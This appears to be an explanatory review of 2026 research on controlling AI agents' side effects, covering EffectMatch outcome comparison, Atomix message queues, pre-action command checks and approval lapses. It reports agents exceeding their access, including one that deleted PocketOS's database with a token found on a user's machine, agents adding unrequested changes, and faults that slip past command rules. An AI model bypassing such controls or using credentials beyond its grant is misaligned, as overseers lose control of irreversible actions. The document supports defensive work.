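`A = { invoice 4711: pending → paid }`

`E = { invoice 4711: pending → paid, new notification for invoice 4711 }`

Repeated items count separately in both, so two identical notifications count as two. E is complete if it contains every change the run made within a registered part of the system and EffectMatch can attribute each change to this run. There are three possible verdicts.

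| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Exact | E is complete and equals A |
| Diverged | E is complete and differs from A |
| Indeterminate | nobody can establish that E is complete |

EffectMatch handles the invoice in six steps.

1. The application approves A. EffectMatch ties the approval to the current data and to one run, so nobody can use it twice, or use it after the supplier has been blocked.
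2. EffectMatch examines every route by which the agent's database account could change or send something. It must be able to record or block each one, and it refuses to start if it finds a route it can't classify.
3. It runs the command inside a transaction and keeps the transaction open. Some triggers normally wait until the commit, so it forces them to run now.
4. It builds E from a log of all writes to the registered tables, including writes by triggers.
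5. It compares E with A. The verdict is "diverged", so it rolls back both changes. The invoice is still pending and there is no notification.
6. It saves the rejection, so that a later program doesn't see the command's success message and start reconciling the accounts.

If E had matched A, EffectMatch would have issued a permit tied to this transaction. It would then have checked the routes again and committed only if the result still matched the first check. In one test, somebody gave the database account a new permission while the change was on hold, and the second check caught this in all 20 runs.

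The agent supplies neither A nor E, because it would then be vouching for itself. The comparison can still be too coarse to catch some errors. The invoice example compares only the kind of change, the table and the number of writes, so it can't distinguish a correct import of 200 customers from one with a wrong name. The tests on public database tasks therefore compared the values as well.

### What a complete record requires

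"Complete" refers only to what lies inside the observation boundary, which somebody has to register before the run. Each database task had 11 to 13 registered tables, including some that the request never mentioned. If a trigger writes to one of them, the change appears in E even if nobody expected it. However, whoever registers the tables has to know where triggers might write. EffectMatch also will not run if the agent could call an unrecognised function.

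These requirements exclude many tasks. Zhang and colleagues implemented three of the 21 database tasks in their inventory. Of the remaining 18, five required the agent to create functions, triggers or access policies, and ten needed setup, sequencing or business rules that the prototype did not support.

EffectMatch also locks the registered tables until it commits or rolls back. This keeps other people's changes out of E, and a lock that lasts a few milliseconds does no harm. But if an agent worked under such a lock for 20 minutes, Omar, Priya and Dana couldn't add their calendar events until it finished.

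An agent working on a private copy doesn't need a lock, but the copy may be out of date when the agent finishes. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by cancelling a transaction if an earlier one has meanwhile changed something it read. In 100 simulated trials with four agents working on the same order, this prevented every conflict, whereas agents without transactions caused about five conflicts per trial.

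### Systems that can and cannot hold a change

EffectMatch divides systems into three classes according to how much control they allow.

| Class | What EffectMatch can do | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Promotable, such as a database transaction or a draft on a server | hold the change, inspect it and then commit it | discards the change |
| Mediated, such as a remote service that only a controlled gateway can reach | write the request itself from A, send it and read the result back | stops later steps, but the change remains |
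| Opaque, meaning any other outside service | restrict the requests that pass through it and look for evidence afterwards | stops later steps, but the change remains |

The gateway in the mediated class must hold the only credentials for the service and must prevent a repeated request from taking effect twice. Because the gateway writes the request from A, the agent can't add an extra field, but the service may still do something unexpected with a correct request.

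In all 20 test runs on an opaque service that made an unapproved change, EffectMatch recorded the mismatch and blocked the next step, but the change remained. In a test on GitHub, it detected all 40 cases in which an issue's title had changed, but left the new title in place.

### Tests with planted errors

The evidence that EffectMatch stops bad changes comes from errors the researchers planted. For three database tasks, they left the SQL command unchanged but added triggers that made an extra write, removed a requested row or altered a value. They ran each faulty version of each task three times, for 27 runs in total.

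One experiment compared EffectMatch with a rule that inspects each command before it runs and checks which tables it writes to. The rule stopped all nine commands that openly wrote to an unapproved table. It let through all nine runs with a hidden extra write and all 18 with a missing row or an altered value. It could hardly have caught these faults, because the command's text was the same with and without the faulty trigger. EffectMatch blocked all 27 of these faulty runs and committed all nine correct runs. Ordinary transactions without a comparison committed all 27 faulty runs, so a transaction prevents such faults only if some check decides whether to commit it.

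The researchers also tested EffectMatch on 12 tasks in shopping, customer support and travel. In one, a customer wants to cancel whatever part of an order can still be cancelled. The approved outcome cancels an unshipped phone case, refunds 35 and leaves the delivered phone alone. When a planted error raised the refund to 36, EffectMatch rejected the result. Across the 12 tasks, it rejected all 117 wrong results and kept all 36 correct runs.

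A larger test used 206 business tasks, with three runs of each version. It included a simpler safeguard that discards a run whenever a tool reports an error.

| Out of 618 runs each | No check | Discard on a tool error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct run, right result kept | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| One write left out, wrong result saved | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| One write repeated, wrong result saved | 138 | 138 | 0 |

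The simpler safeguard lost 21 correct results because the runs that produced them had hit an error and recovered. It also missed every harmful repetition, since repeating a write often causes no error.

EffectMatch's perfect score in this test is limited evidence, because the 618 correct runs replayed 206 recorded sequences of tool calls, and the approved outcomes came from an earlier replay of the same sequences. The test shows that EffectMatch doesn't wrongly reject a run that matches its reference, but not that it would accept a different, equally good solution.

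The researchers independently worked out the approved outcomes for only 15 tasks (three database tasks and 12 business tasks), using the request, the starting data and the business rules. In one of these tasks, the detailed instructions implied nine employees, but the last sentence specified ten. The researchers followed the detailed instructions, but an agent could reasonably have followed the last sentence and had its work rejected.

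Tests with live agents covered six of these tasks in 108 runs, half of which used EffectMatch. The agents produced the right result every time, so it is still unknown how often EffectMatch would stop a real agent's mistake. In three runs, EffectMatch at first failed to save a correct result because the agent never signalled that it had finished. The researchers fixed this and repeated those runs successfully.

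A smaller experiment gives the most direct evidence that goal checks can miss unrequested changes. In four tasks from ToolSandbox, a benchmark for digital assistants, the researchers added a reminder that the user hadn't asked for. All 12 runs with the extra reminder passed the benchmark's own goal checks, but EffectMatch rejected them all.

Much simpler systems could do some of this. The database's ordinary audit records were enough to expose the hidden write. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a check inside the transaction could also reject it, if the check had access to the same approved outcome and to every change.

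EffectMatch adds little running time. Across 18 business tasks, the typical run took 4.35 times as long with it, but the increase was only about 1.08 milliseconds. For a database operation with five changes, examining the routes raised the median time from 13.29 to 29.13 milliseconds. Comparing 500 changes took under 3 milliseconds. These figures exclude the language model's time and any delay from remote services. They also exclude the human work of registering tables and specifying the approved outcomes, which is probably the larger burden.

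### Checks before the agent acts

Checking a proposed action requires less control over the system than holding back its effects, and it can also be used for actions that can't be undone. Some checks are simple rules about commands. A rule in *Soteria* (2026) requires any database command that deletes rows to contain a WHERE clause, which limits the deletion to rows that meet a condition. This stops an agent from emptying a table by forgetting the condition, but it doesn't stop `DELETE FROM files WHERE 1 = 1`, which contains the clause and still deletes every row.

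In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested automatic checks on two kinds of action. For shell commands, the check tests whether the syntax is valid, the program exists and it accepts the options given. On 9,930 test commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones, taking about 2.5 milliseconds per command. Checking only the syntax and the program's existence caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms.

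The results on editing files matter more for side effects, because a misplaced edit can destroy text the agent wasn't asked to change. If somebody inserts a line above lines 40 to 52 before an agent replaces them by number, the edit overwrites the wrong lines and still reports success. In Althoubi's tests, a shift of one line caused silent corruption in 99.1% of cases. An edit that quotes the text it replaces usually fails visibly if that text has moved or changed. Althoubi's own tool rejects any edit whose target is unclear, and it made one misplaced edit in 8,320 trials. However, it applied only 51% of single edits to files that had changed, compared with 98% for a method that accepts looser matches.

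Althoubi argues that rollback can't deal with silent failures because it starts only when somebody notices an error. This is true of the safeguard that discards a run when a tool reports an error, but EffectMatch rolls back whenever the changes don't match, even if there was no error. Althoubi's checks only establish that an action can work as written, so a valid command that deletes file 212 would pass. The faulty commands and edits were artificial, and all 51 actions that Althoubi collected from a real model were valid.

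A check made before an action can use only the information available at that point. Zhang and colleagues showed this with 38 pairs of cases. One case in each pair was harmless and the other had a hidden effect, but the information available beforehand was identical. An approver that treats identical information identically must allow both cases or stop both, so if it allows x of the harmless cases, it can stop at most 38 − x of the cases with hidden effects. GPT-5.6 Sol allowed 8 pairs and stopped 30, by refusing them or referring them to a person. Comparing the outcomes after execution correctly distinguished the two cases in all 38 pairs.

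A language model could try to predict the hidden effects. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) let a model's predictions block an agent's actions. On office-style tasks, safety scores rose by 3 to 10 points for all four models tested, but three of them completed less of their work and the average task used 6.3 times as many tokens. On simulated household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both safe and successful rose for only one of the four. Some of the safety gains remained even when the researchers corrupted the predictions, so not all of the benefit came from accurate predictions.

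### Asking the database what a query will match

Before deleting records from a database, an agent can check which ones it would remove by running a search with the same filter, the condition that selects the records. *MongoBench* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models can predict the matches without running the search. Each of its 300 questions shows a small collection, averaging about eight records, and a filter for the database system MongoDB. The model has to name exactly the records that match, and a real MongoDB server supplies the correct answer.

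| Model | Correct without help | Correct when it could run searches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.1% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 72.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.1% | 92.1% |

The first, second and fourth models in the table wrote the questions, and they got 10% to 31% of their own questions wrong. Many of the errors came from MongoDB's less obvious rules. For example, a search for customers whose end date is null (empty) also finds customers whose records have no end date field. An agent that deletes with this filter may remove far more customer records than intended.

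The direction of the errors matters for safety. When Claude Opus 4.8 was wrong, it usually left out matching records (63% of its errors), so it would have underestimated what a deletion would remove. GPT-5.5 usually erred by including records that didn't match, which would have caused a false alarm.

Access to the database didn't fully solve the problem, because a model can run a different search from the one it meant to check. On 28% of the questions, none of Gemini 3.1 Pro's searches passed a check against the original filter, and it answered about 22 of these questions wrongly in each round. In one case it put extra quotation marks around a field's name, so the server searched for a field that didn't exist and correctly found nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend running the original filter and returning the database's answer unchanged.

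These error rates probably overstate the problem for everyday filters, because every question combines three or four known traps. A preview by search shows which records a command will select, but not what else will happen when the command runs. For the invoice, it would return number 4711 but not show the notification. Somebody may also add a matching record between the search and the deletion, unless the database prevents this.

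### Sent messages and payments

A program can hold an email to a journalist before it is sent, but nobody can take it back afterwards. Cordon and Atomix both queue outgoing messages and release them only when the rest of the work has passed its checks. In Mohammadi and colleagues' example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. Atomix makes the bookings immediately because it can cancel them later, but it holds the email and tells the agent that the email is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email. The hotel has still seen the booking, though, and may charge a fee.

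Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 messages that should never have gone out, for example because a later step had failed. Atomix sent none of them, while a method that undoes effects afterwards sent 400. Atomix also delivered all 500 legitimate messages. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled email as reversible, Atomix sent 300 of the unwanted messages, so the protection depends on somebody classifying each tool correctly.

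A queue doesn't suit tasks where the agent needs the recipient's answer before it can continue. The message then has to go out mid-run, when a verifier can check only what has happened so far. If a run ends with two held messages to different services, the first may go out and the second fail. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that their system can't prevent this, because the two services have no common way to commit.

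If the reply to a payment request is lost, the agent may not know whether the payment went through. EffectMatch sends the request only once. If no reply comes and it can't establish what happened, it records the verdict "indeterminate", doesn't resend the request and blocks the next step. It did this in all 20 tests of a lost reply, while a program without such a rule repeated the request and caused a duplicate each time. Somebody still has to find out whether the money arrived. If a refund is needed, EffectMatch treats it as a new action that requires its own approval.

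An approval can also lapse while an action is waiting. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover what the agent did. In the other five, it remained in force after the facts behind it had changed, for instance because somebody rewrote the approved script. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service check the approval at the moment it carries out the action. In 12 test runs, somebody withdrew the agent's permission to publish a piece of software before publication. A service that checked only whether the software had changed published it all 12 times, and a service that also checked the permission never did.

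All of this fails if the agent can bypass the program that holds its actions. *Guarded Commits* (2026) therefore requires that program, not the agent, to have the credential for any irreversible action. Coding agents can typically access the user's credentials when they run commands. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used an access token it had found on the user's machine, so a queue for deletions would not have stopped it while that token still worked.
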